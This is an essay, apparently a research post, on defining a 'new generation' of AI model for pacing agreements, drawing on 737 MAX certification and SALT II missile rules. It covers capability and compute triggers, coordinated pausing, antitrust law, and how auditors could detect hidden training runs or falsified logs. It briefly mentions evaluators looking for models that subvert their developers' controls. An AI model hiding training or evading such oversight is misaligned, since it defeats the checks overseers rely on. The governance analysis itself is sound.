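Aviation regulators use a definition closer to "substantially modified". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. A manufacturer that changes the design needs a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate the aircraft almost from the beginning. Otherwise, the manufacturer applies to amend the existing certificate. A significant change generally has to meet current safety rules, but parts of the aircraft that the change doesn't affect can stay under older rules.

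Boeing certified the original 737 in 1967. Half a century later, the FAA approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to the same certificate. The MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

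Regulators missed the MAX's problems even though the rules already defined a new type. Boeing and the FAA broadly followed the rules for changed products, but those rules led them to examine the changes one at a time. An international panel of aviation authorities later recommended that regulators assess how changes affect the aircraft as a whole. During flight testing, Boeing had also increased the maximum angle by which MCAS could move the horizontal tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA certification engineers later said they had not known about this, so their assessment described an earlier version of the system.

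Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the documented differences between the MAX and earlier 737s small. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to move to the MAX without costly simulator training. An AI laboratory that had to wait after each new model would have a similar incentive to present each one as a modification of the last.

A new certificate might not have prevented the crashes, since inspectors can also miss flaws in new designs. It also makes sense to review derivatives less strictly, because parts with millions of hours of service are often safer than new ones. But the MAX shows that a short list of changes can be misleading when the changes interact. An AI developer might add better memory, a longer reinforcement-learning run and access to a new tool, and pass a separate review of each, yet the combination could do something that no reviewer had tested.

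### What an AI agreement could copy

A list of parameters is a better test of a new type than a phrase like "substantially modified," which would have given governments arguing over the SS-25 nothing to measure. SALT II's list was imperfect, but it reduced that dispute to a few measurements, and START could then fix the weak ones. A change in any one parameter was enough to make a missile a new type, so neither side could offset a heavier payload with a shorter missile. A list for AI models would have to include some measure of capability, or the parties would end up like the SALT negotiators, who argued about weight when the danger was mobility.

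SALT's 5 percent threshold would be far too small for AI. Missile dimensions stay the same for years, whereas DeepSeek's V3.1, plainly an update, would have exceeded it on training data alone. Even for missiles, START raised most of its thresholds. A threshold has to be larger than both the measurement error and the changes that everyone regards as routine.

The parties should declare their baselines before a dispute arises. When a laboratory joins an agreement, it could file the compute, test scores and hash of its reference model. If it waited until somebody challenged its next model, it would have the same incentive as the Soviet government to be vague about the old one. Another clause of SALT II handled this well. It limited enlargement of a missile silo to 32 percent of the original volume, and for existing silos it defined "original" as the volume on 26 May 1972, so repeated small enlargements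 could not move the baseline.

SALT II also counted launchers by type. If either side had developed and tested one launcher for missiles with several independently aimed warheads, every launcher of that type counted as able to launch them. An AI agreement could judge every version of a set of weights by the most capable version that anyone had tested. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would then belong to the same type, because they differ only in their safeguards.

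For bombers, the treaty allowed exceptions to this rule when an aircraft's visible features showed that it could not perform the mission. The Soviet Union agreed to alter 31 Myasishchev tanker aircraft so that the United States could tell them from bombers. A safety filter is a much weaker basis for an exception because it may be hard to inspect from outside and the laboratory can switch it off.

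A forum for disputes is also worth copying, if it can decide quickly. More than three years passed between the first SS-25 test and Reagan's announcement, and the two sides still disagreed. A frontier record in AI often lasts less than two months, so a panel on AI models would need to rule within weeks. The agreement would also have to specify whether a disputed model counts as new in the meantime. Treating it as new until then would give the laboratory a reason to supply its data promptly.

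### What has no counterpart in AI

SALT-era missiles had to be tested in the open, where ships and radars could follow their flights, and satellites could photograph the missiles and their silos. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the throw-weight of the SS-25. An outside observer can learn far less from a data centre.

An inspector can also infer something about what a missile can do from its size. A longer, wider missile can usually carry more, so its dimensions limit its possible payloads. The size of a model's weight file is a much poorer guide. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 have the same architecture and 671 billion weights each, so an inspector who measured only their dimensions could not distinguish them.

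## One definition for several laboratories

SALT II could allow each side one new missile because the two arsenals were roughly equal. AI laboratories are less evenly matched, so one rule can affect them very differently. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the laboratories want government-backed guidance that holds every company to the same rules at the same time. But "the same rules" could mean that every laboratory is allowed to improve by the same amount, or that all of them must stop at the same level.

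### Three reference points

Under a capability rule, a new generation begins when a model's score reaches a boundary. If d is the agreed step, an agreement between several laboratories can set the boundary in three ways:

- Against each laboratory's own best model. The boundary is B + d, where B is the highest score that laboratory has reached.
- Against the industry's best model. The boundary is F + d, where F is the highest score at any laboratory.
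- At a fixed level. The boundary is a number L in the agreement, whatever anyone has reached so far.

In an invented example, the best models of laboratories P, Q and R score 160, 155 and 148 on a capability index. The step is 5 points, and the agreement allows no new generation between 1 January and 1 July. Where the agreement uses a fixed level, that level is 162. The table gives each laboratory's boundary, with the distance to it in brackets.

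| Laboratory | Own best | Industry's best | Fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (160) | 165 (5) | 165 (5) | 162 (2) |
| Q (155) | 160 (5) | 165 (10) | 162 (7) |
| R (148) | 153 (5) | 165 (17) | 162 (14) |

A laboratory can't necessarily use all of this room. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so suppose that each laboratory would gain 7 points in six months without a rule. On 1 July the scores would be as follows, counting "just below the boundary" as the boundary itself:

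| Rule | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 167 | 162 | 155 |
| Own best | 165 | 160 | 153 |
| Industry's best | 165 | 162 | 155 |
| Fixed level of 162 | 162 | 162 | 155 |

Measuring against each laboratory's own best slows all three equally and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Measuring against the industry's best slows only P, whose lead over Q shrinks from 5 points to 3. The fixed level slows P the most, and Q catches up with P.

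The first two rules hold the frontier to the same 5 points, so a drafter who cares only about the frontier has no reason to slow Q and R. But the industry's best is a poor reference for triggering tests, as it is for waiting periods. R could climb from 148 to almost 165 without starting a generation, so nobody would have to test its models on the way.

Which laboratories a fixed level burdens depends on the number chosen, even though a fixed level looks like the most even-handed option. A level of 170 would not bind anyone before July. A level of 158 would already be below P's best model, so P would have to withdraw that model or get an exemption, and it probably would not sign without the exemption.

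The agreement also has to cover what happens after July. Suppose P then finishes a model that scores 166. If the reference is the industry's best, the boundary rises to 171 for everyone, so P's rivals can reach a higher score before their models count as a new generation. If the agreement allowed only one new generation across the industry every six months, all three laboratories would race to be first on 1 July.

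### Catching up and keeping a lead

If the gaps stay constant in points while the pace slows, they grow longer in time. At 14 points a year, P's 5-point lead over Q is about 4.3 months. A limit of 5 points every six months reduces the pace to 10 points a year, which lengthens that lead to six months and P's lead over R from about ten months to more than fourteen.

That time is valuable. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says that laboratories recover a significant part of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and margins fall. Each week of delay shortens that period. A pacing agreement that delayed P's and Q's next models equally could leave P better off than no agreement.

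Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. Only the first of the three rules comes close to achieving this for the leading company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. In his second essay, Amodei writes that a leading company is better placed to pull others towards responsible practices, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

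Protecting a lead could improve safety. If P is four months ahead, it can use three of them for testing and still be first. If all three laboratories sit just below 162, a company that takes an extra month may fall from first to last. But a lead improves safety only if the leader uses the time for testing, and an agreement can't assume that it will. Letting followers catch up also prevents one company from keeping an advantage that it gained before the rules existed.

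A drafter could compromise by allowing each follower the normal step plus half its distance from the leader. Q's boundary would be 162.5 and R's 159. These boundaries would not slow either follower at a normal rate of progress, but they would prevent R from jumping 17 points at once.

Small errors in dating models matter a lot when laboratories are this close. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is almost half the gap between American companies. But six weeks corresponds to only about 1.6 points on the index, less than the usual uncertainty in a new model's score.

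Ambiguous wording can move a boundary even further. In the earlier example, the 14-day wait ended on 15 March or 3 June, depending on which stage counted as the end of training. If P used one reading and Q the other, the 80-day difference could be as large as the real gap between P and Q.

### Different schedules, different models

The same rule can slow one laboratory and not another, even if both improve at the same average rate. Suppose that laboratory P makes a single 14-point jump each year, while laboratory Q gains the same total through small monthly updates. Under the rule, a new generation begins when a model scores 5 points above the reference model, and that model becomes the new reference. Generations must be at least six months apart. P begins one generation a year, so the rule never delays it. Q would begin one every 4.3 months, so it has to slow down by nearly 30 percent.

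Fixed rungs every 5 points, with six months for each rung crossed, would remove this advantage. P's jump would cross two or three rungs and use up 12 or 18 months. Over several years, both laboratories would average 10 points a year.

Differences in size cause a similar problem for compute rules. If each laboratory may quadruple its own largest training run every six months, a laboratory whose largest run used 10²⁵ FLOP needs two increases to overtake a rival's existing run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A newcomer has no previous run to quadruple, so the agreement would have to assign it a starting figure.

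Rivals also need to measure progress in the same way. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pretraining has improved over time, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed the figure as a pacing measure. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

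It is an attractive yardstick because a laboratory can compute it cheaply during training. But companies divide text into tokens differently, and the formula is

perplexity = e^(total loss / number of tokens)

Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 500. If one company's software divides the passage into 200 tokens, its model has a perplexity of 12.2. If the other company's software divides it into 250, its model has a perplexity of 7.4. The companies could fix this by dividing the loss by the number of characters instead and agreeing on a secret test text. The measure would still miss most of what happens in post-training, including a long reinforcement-learning run on an old base model.

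Unreleased models create a different problem. Suppose P has an internal model that scores 168. If the industry's best includes internal models, the true boundary is 173, but Q sees only P's public score of 160 and puts the boundary at 165. An auditor could tell Q the correct boundary without naming P, but Q could subtract 5 and work out the score of its rival's secret model. A fixed level avoids this because no laboratory needs to know another's score.

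Measuring each laboratory against its own best model doesn't require sharing scores either, but it gives laboratories a reason to rush to finish models before signing. If P finishes and declares its 168 model in time, its boundary is 173 instead of 165. The agreement could discourage this by using each laboratory's best model on a date before negotiations began, much as arms negotiators used a missile silo's size on a past date as the baseline.

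### Copying and outsiders

Followers can also close a gap by copying. Suppose R trains a model on answers from P's public product and reaches 158. Under a rule that measures R against its own best, R has gone 5 points past its boundary and broken the rule, but under one that uses the industry's best or a fixed level of 162, it hasn't started a generation. Measuring each laboratory against its own best therefore protects P from imitation as well as from rivals' research. P would welcome that protection, but it has little to do with spacing out new capabilities. Limiting copying does have some safety value, because copying gives R a much better research assistant than it had before.

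If Q publishes its weights, R can download the 155-point model and use it the same day. Someone then has to decide whether this model counts as R's own best. If it does, R's boundary rises from 153 to 160, and any laboratory could raise the boundaries of all weaker ones by publishing a model. If it doesn't, R's boundary stays at 153, so R may use a 155-point model but not build one.

Developers outside the agreement make the industry's best harder to define. If F includes their models, members are allowed to keep up with an outsider that overtakes them, but the outsider then sets the pace. If F excludes those models, members could fall behind and stay behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the fear among American companies and officials that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China, where open-weight models are closing the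 gap.

How soon that could happen depends on how much the members slow down. At 14 points a year, a lead of six to 12 months is 7 to 14 points. If the members slowed to 10 points a year and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the lead would last between 21 months and three and a half years. It could last longer, because part of the Chinese laboratories' speed comes from following American ones. A full pause would end the lead in six to 12 months.

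A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which The New Indian Express describes, models such a race between two players. Its four parameters are the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize. Depending on their values, both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. In the last case, the laggard stops racing if it comes to think a catastrophe would do more harm, but not if it has fewer chips. If the model is right, sharing evidence of danger with a laggard could do more for an agreement than restricting its hardware. But the model has only two players, so it can't represent a group like P, Q and R, in which a laboratory may be ahead of one rival and behind another.

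### Who decides that a model is new

The developer knows its model best and can classify it quickly, but it also gains most from calling the model an update rather than a new generation. Rival laboratories have the expertise too, but they would want the model to count as a new generation, and they might learn the developer's methods while checking it.

An outside auditor is a better choice if all the laboratories use the same one, because with several auditors each company could look for the most lenient. The auditor's independence is also a concern. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, notes that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, although METR says that it takes no money from AI companies. The piece adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Neither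 fact shows that an evaluator has misjudged a model, but P's rivals would have reason to object if P alone chose and paid the auditor who decided when each of them had to wait.

Governments can compel laboratories to cooperate. Amodei's plan would let the authorities block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, under a defined procedure, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). His 60- to 90-day wait would apply to frontier models with greatly improved capabilities, so someone would have to decide how much improvement is enough. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in many areas. If states could also write their own definitions of a new model, they could disagree about whether a given model was new or an update.

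US officials have already made such a comparison. Nolan reports that the Trump administration suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 under export controls. It then made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials had found capabilities similar to those that led to the Anthropic restrictions. In effect, they applied a fixed level of capability to both companies. Nolan adds that the administration acted with few rules and little transparency, so a company could hardly have known in advance what that level was.

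### A failed test instead of a generation

Laboratories could coordinate without deciding which models are new. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that one laboratory's failed safety test should make the others pause too. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons.
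2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and does the same with similar models.
3. Other developers receive a warning. They also pause work on similar models, restrict access to those already in use and stop publishing related research.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

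This trigger is more closely tied to danger than a count of generations is, and a harmless improvement doesn't delay anyone. But the scheme doesn't limit the pace of progress as long as models keep passing. Alaga and Schuett also leave open where the danger threshold should be and which models count as "similar", though they suggest architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria for similarity.

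Similarity is as hard to define as a generation. Suppose P's 160-point model fails a hacking test. If "similar" means within 5 points, Q has to stop and R can continue. If it means having a similar design, Q might be able to continue and R might have to stop. The companies would need to settle the definition beforehand, because otherwise they would be arguing about it just when a pause was most urgent.

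The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
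| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett prefer a mutual auditor in the short term and a legal requirement eventually. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93 percent agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Support for having laboratories scrutinise each other was only modest.

Competition could distort the trigger. A laboratory that is behind might want a pause to catch up, and a leader might dishonestly trigger one to delay its rivals. Alaga and Schuett propose transparent tests and whistleblower protection as remedies. They also warn that companies could keep improving their algorithms on small models during a pause, then make a sudden leap when it ends. Companies could do the same during a required minimum gap between releases.

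### What the companies have agreed since

No company has publicly adopted the 2023 scheme as a joint rule. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so verifiably. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's requirements that several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop under the same conditions and that each be able to verify that the others have stopped. Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

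There was more agreement on evaluators than on limits. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support after Amodei's September essay, and that Altman promised to admit independent evaluators. Trump rejected a slowdown, and Chinese state media called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. AP reported later that month that Trump and six technology chiefs had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and external auditors.

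*OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the two companies published separate plans within hours of each other on 30 November. Neither plan commits the companies to a shared boundary between generations. Evaluators could check whether each company keeps its own promises, but not whether both companies mean the same thing by "new model".

### Why a shared limit may be illegal

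Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach known as the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement whatever the justification. These "per se" violations include price-fixing and agreements between competitors to limit output.

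Felstead argues that a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A promise among laboratories not to release a new generation before July looks much the same. Clear terms, notification, verification and penalties make such an agreement work, but they also help a plaintiff prove that it exists, and a precise definition of a generation would have both effects.

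Safety might not be a sufficient defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient towards monitored pauses triggered by a failed test, because the possible harm from AI is catastrophic and falls mainly on people who neither buy nor sell it. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state attorneys general.

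Holland & Knight contrasts companies' joint promise to slow capability development with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend, but it leaves out the shared timetable that a pacing agreement needs.

The choice of reference point may also affect the legal risk, though no court has considered the question. Limiting each laboratory to one step above its own best model would preserve the gaps between competitors, which could look like dividing up a market. Measuring from the industry's best model would require companies to reveal the scores of unreleased models, at least to an intermediary. A fixed level tied to a specific danger would look more like an ordinary safety standard.

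### Legal routes to an agreement

Companies could make commitments independently, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait. Such promises raise little antitrust concern. But without discussing their commitments, companies couldn't negotiate a common definition, and each would have to guess whether its rivals would follow.

Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be more effective. Alaga and Schuett also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four AI companies founded in 2023, could make pausing a condition of membership. Felstead considers a shared auditor more defensible than a direct agreement, but notes that one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. US law gives joint research ventures some protection, which Holland & Knight calls partial.

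The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead would like the guidance to explain when a pause could be judged under the rule of reason. That would help, but state attorneys general don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted a waiver, in addition to guidance, to let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on pace. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and proposes structured safety talks instead. The American Conservative fears that pacing rules would create a cartel, because new companies would struggle to afford compliance. A narrow waiver could reduce these risks by covering only discussions of a published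 boundary between generations, and excluding prices, customers and product plans.

Congress could avoid most of the problem by writing the limit into law. Companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, and a statute also binds companies that would never join voluntarily. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

Hammond, the policy analyst who wants buffers between steps in capability, has proposed a quicker route under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that helps the US government secure supplies for national defence. Section 708 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic.

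In the statement Mowshowitz reproduces, Hammond suggests "a DPA 708-style agreement" for AI. An industry consortium would get narrow antitrust exemptions to share safety and security practices. It would also fund an independent body to evaluate models and monitor their internal use, and it would enforce a protocol for coordinated delays. Hammond admits this leaves the question of China open.

This route could be faster than new legislation, but it needs an administration willing to sponsor a slowdown, and Trump has rejected a slowdown. The protocol would also need to define the step that triggers a delay. Joining would be voluntary, so a laboratory that disliked the definition could stay out.

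## A combined definition, and how it could be checked or evaded

A delay protocol like Hammond's needs a written trigger. Each criterion misses something that another would catch, so a clause can combine them. The clause below is an invented example with illustrative numbers.

1. Each laboratory's reference model is the most capable model it had, released or not, on a date before negotiations began. The laboratory files the model's compute, test scores and hash with a shared auditor.
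2. A new generation begins at a laboratory on the first day that any of these events occurs:
   - Pretraining: the laboratory starts a pretraining run, from random weights or from an existing model, that will use at least a quarter as much compute as its largest earlier run.
   - Compute: the effective compute behind one of its models reaches 4 times the reference model's, or later 16 times, 64 times and so on.
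   - Capability: one of its models scores 5 points above the reference model on an agreed index, in an agreed harness, or later 10 points, 15 points and so on.
   - Time: twelve months have passed since the last generation began.
3. A generation covers one compute line and one capability line. A second line of either kind counts as another generation.
4. The laboratory classifies each run before it starts. The auditor classifies the finished model after testing it.
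5. In a doubtful case, the model counts as new until the laboratory shows that it isn't. The auditor must rule within 21 days.
6. The parties revise the numbers every twelve months.

The agreement requires a wait of six months for each generation, so a laboratory whose model counts as two generations has to wait twelve months before it begins another. A generation that begins only because time has passed requires a full assessment but no wait.

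Suppose a laboratory starts a large pretraining run on 1 January 2027, which begins a generation. In June, the finished model scores 8 points above the reference model, crossing the 5-point line. This does not begin another generation, because the January generation already covers one such line. If further training raises the score to 10 points in September, another generation begins, which the agreement allows from 1 July. If the June model had scored 11 points above the reference, it would have counted as two generations, and the next could not have begun before 1 January 2028. Over a long period, the laboratory can gain at most 10 points a year, while the frontier has recently gained about 14.

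### Why each part is there

The word "or" between the triggers matters most. With GPT-4.5 as the reference model, GPT-5 would probably not have set off either of the first two triggers, but its score would have crossed two capability lines. If the clause had joined its triggers with "and", a laboratory could have avoided it by staying under any one of them.

The compute trigger fixes the efficiency factor in advance, say at threefold growth a year, so that a laboratory can work out before training whether a model would meet the trigger. A fixed rate would miss a sudden discovery that improved efficiency, but the capability trigger would detect the resulting gain afterwards. The time trigger covers changes that none of the other measures detect. It imposes no waiting period, because the passage of time does not by itself mean that AI has advanced.

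Every change is measured from the reference model, so a series of small weekly updates can't cross a line unnoticed. The lines also stay at fixed distances from the reference model, so an error in one model's score doesn't move later lines.

Classifying a run in advance need not add much paperwork. Amodei's first principle would require a risk assessment when training starts and another when internal use begins, Mynavi News reports, and the classification could go into the same filings. Later tests can overturn the classification. If a run planned as an update gains 6 points, a generation begins on the day the auditor discovers this. If the laboratory classified the run as a new generation, it gets its step back only if it abandons the run and deletes the weights. A disappointing first score is not enough, because it is weak evidence of how far post-training could take a new base model. Returning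 the step also removes a reason to keep a misbehaving model just because it used up the year's allowance.

In doubtful cases a model is presumed to be new, so whoever holds the records has to prove otherwise. The Soviet government gained from withholding its data in the dispute over the SS-25, but under this clause withholding records would leave the model classified as new. The 21-day limit stops the auditor from using a doubt to impose a pause.

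Revision is necessary because benchmarks eventually become too easy. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues also lets the parties change its thresholds after it takes effect. The old numbers should stay in force until the parties agree on new ones, because otherwise any laboratory that preferred no limit could refuse to renew them.

### The clause and the six hard cases

In the table, "new" means the model begins a generation. The internal model has a new base, five times the reference model's compute and a score 8 points higher. The reinforcement-learning run adds 5 percent to a model's compute and 6 points to its score. The compute column counts operations without adjusting for efficiency, and the capability column assumes a 5-point step in a fixed harness.

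| Case | Name and release | Lineage | Compute | Capability | Wait after training | Combined clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights, two names | New for each name | Same | Same | Same | No new wait | Same |
| Model used only internally | Not counted | New | New | New | Wait starts | New, from the start of pretraining |
| Long reinforcement-learning run on an old base | New only if renamed | Same | Same | New | Wait starts | New, once tests show the rise |
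| Small distilled model equal to an old flagship | New | New, if trained from random weights | Same | Same | No wait, since it sets no record | Same |
| Unchanged weights, better harness | New only if renamed | Same | Same | Same | No new wait | Same, until the twelve-month assessment |
| Training that never ends | New only if renamed | Same | New at four times | New at 5 points | Never starts, or never ends | New at the first line a checkpoint reaches, or after twelve months |

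The combined clause mostly gives the same result as the capability column. The other triggers seldom change the result, but they produce it sooner, by several months for the internal model. The parties can also rely on them if the tests become too easy or a laboratory manipulates its scores.

### False alarms and misses

Routine updates would sometimes set off the capability trigger by chance. Suppose a model is really 4 points above the reference, and its score is about as uncertain as GPT-5.2 Pro's, with a 90 percent interval roughly 4 points wide. A single test would then show a rise of 5 points or more about 22 percent of the time. If the auditor tests an updated version every month and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in six months is 77 percent.

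Requiring a second test to confirm the first would cut that to about 25 percent, but it would also raise the chance of missing a model that has really gained 6 points, in any one month, from 22 to 39 percent. I would accept the extra misses for a rule that imposes a six-month wait, because next month's test offers another chance to catch them.

The pretraining trigger produces a different kind of false alarm. A laboratory might retrain its base model on newer or cleaner data and get a model that is safer but no more capable. This would still count as a new generation, so some laboratories would patch an old base model that they ought to replace. Classifying small updates also creates paperwork. The auditor could exempt from classification any update that adds less than 0.1 percent to the reference model's compute, as long as exempt updates still count towards the total and the monthly test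 covers them.

The clause also misses some risks. A large improvement in hacking ability alone may barely change a general index, so thresholds for particular dangers would have to trigger tests regardless of a model's generation. The distilled model in the table does not start a new generation, although developers could run far more copies of it than of the flagship it matches.

### Evidence for each trigger

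To check the pretraining trigger, an auditor would start with the training logs, which record when a run began, which weights it began from and how much data it was due to process. Because a laboratory could falsify its logs, the auditor should compare them with records kept for other reasons, such as chip reservations and electricity bills.

Compute records allow a separate calculation:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak achieved

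For example, 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 60 days at 40 percent of that peak, perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The auditor can compare this result with the estimate based on the number of weights and tokens.

Finding a run that the laboratory left out of its records is harder. The auditor would have to add up the time every chip spent on training, research and customers, plus its idle time, and check whether the total matched the time available on all the chips the company owns. If a laboratory with 100,000 such chips couldn't account for 5 percent of their time over those 60 days, the gap could hide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic now requires tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, which should make this accounting easier.

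A foreign government would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues propose locating them through supply-chain tracking, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers, then monitoring whether each cluster is training new models or running existing ones. They consider this practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

Hashes can show whether two files of weights are identical, but not how much they differ. To check descent, the auditor could take one stored checkpoint, repeat a short stretch of the logged training and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the laboratory has falsified ten of them. Repeating 50 at random would use about 5 percent of the original compute and have a 40 percent chance of including at least one false stretch.

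To check the capability trigger, the auditor has to run the agreed tests on unreleased models with their safeguards off. Companies already have relevant evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's risk report relied substantially on non-public material, including internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

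### What embedded evaluators can see

In January 2026, before Anthropic or OpenAI had embedded evaluators, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time evaluators get. An evaluator applying the clause would need all three, and Anthropic and OpenAI provide them to very different degrees.

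Anthropic's arrangement is the broader one. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. METR had less access when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, relying on internal documents that the company chose to share, written answers and interviews with key employees. For that review, Anthropic also told METR how much effective compute had grown between models.

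METR's current access is probably enough to date a pretraining run and to test an unreleased model, but it excludes model architecture and customer data. If architecture includes the number of weights, METR can't use the rule of thumb for compute, and it might not notice that Anthropic had enlarged an old network instead of starting a new one. The lack of customer data could make it hard to confirm that chips listed as serving customers were doing so.

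Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Infobae reports that Anthropic regards details of its compute and training as commercially sensitive. A ruling under the clause could avoid most of the conflict between public reporting and commercial secrecy, because the public needs to know only when a generation began and which trigger began it.

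OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its general list of what assessors may receive is long. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes it as including checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with researchers. The terms for each of the four organisations are narrower:

- METR will assess misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with access to relevant checkpoints and monitoring records for that run.
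- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert their developers' controls. They can use selected models and checkpoints, some of them unreleased.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to a handful of models.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these assignments includes checking when pretraining starts or how much compute the whole company uses. An assessor might come across evidence of a new generation, but could not be sure of having seen all the training runs.

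The assessors also face limits on what they can report. Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company, although OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the full findings. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to explain its limitations publicly an essential part of the deal. According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

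NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) observed that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to that level. Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilot because OpenAI chose credible assessors and gave them worthwhile work without being forced to.

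Auditors may be limited by time as much as by permission. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Auditing a year of training records would take more work than that investigation.

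*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. That is sensible for a security flaw, but for a generation boundary, the wait should run from the event itself so that a delay in publishing doesn't move the date.

### Ways round the clause

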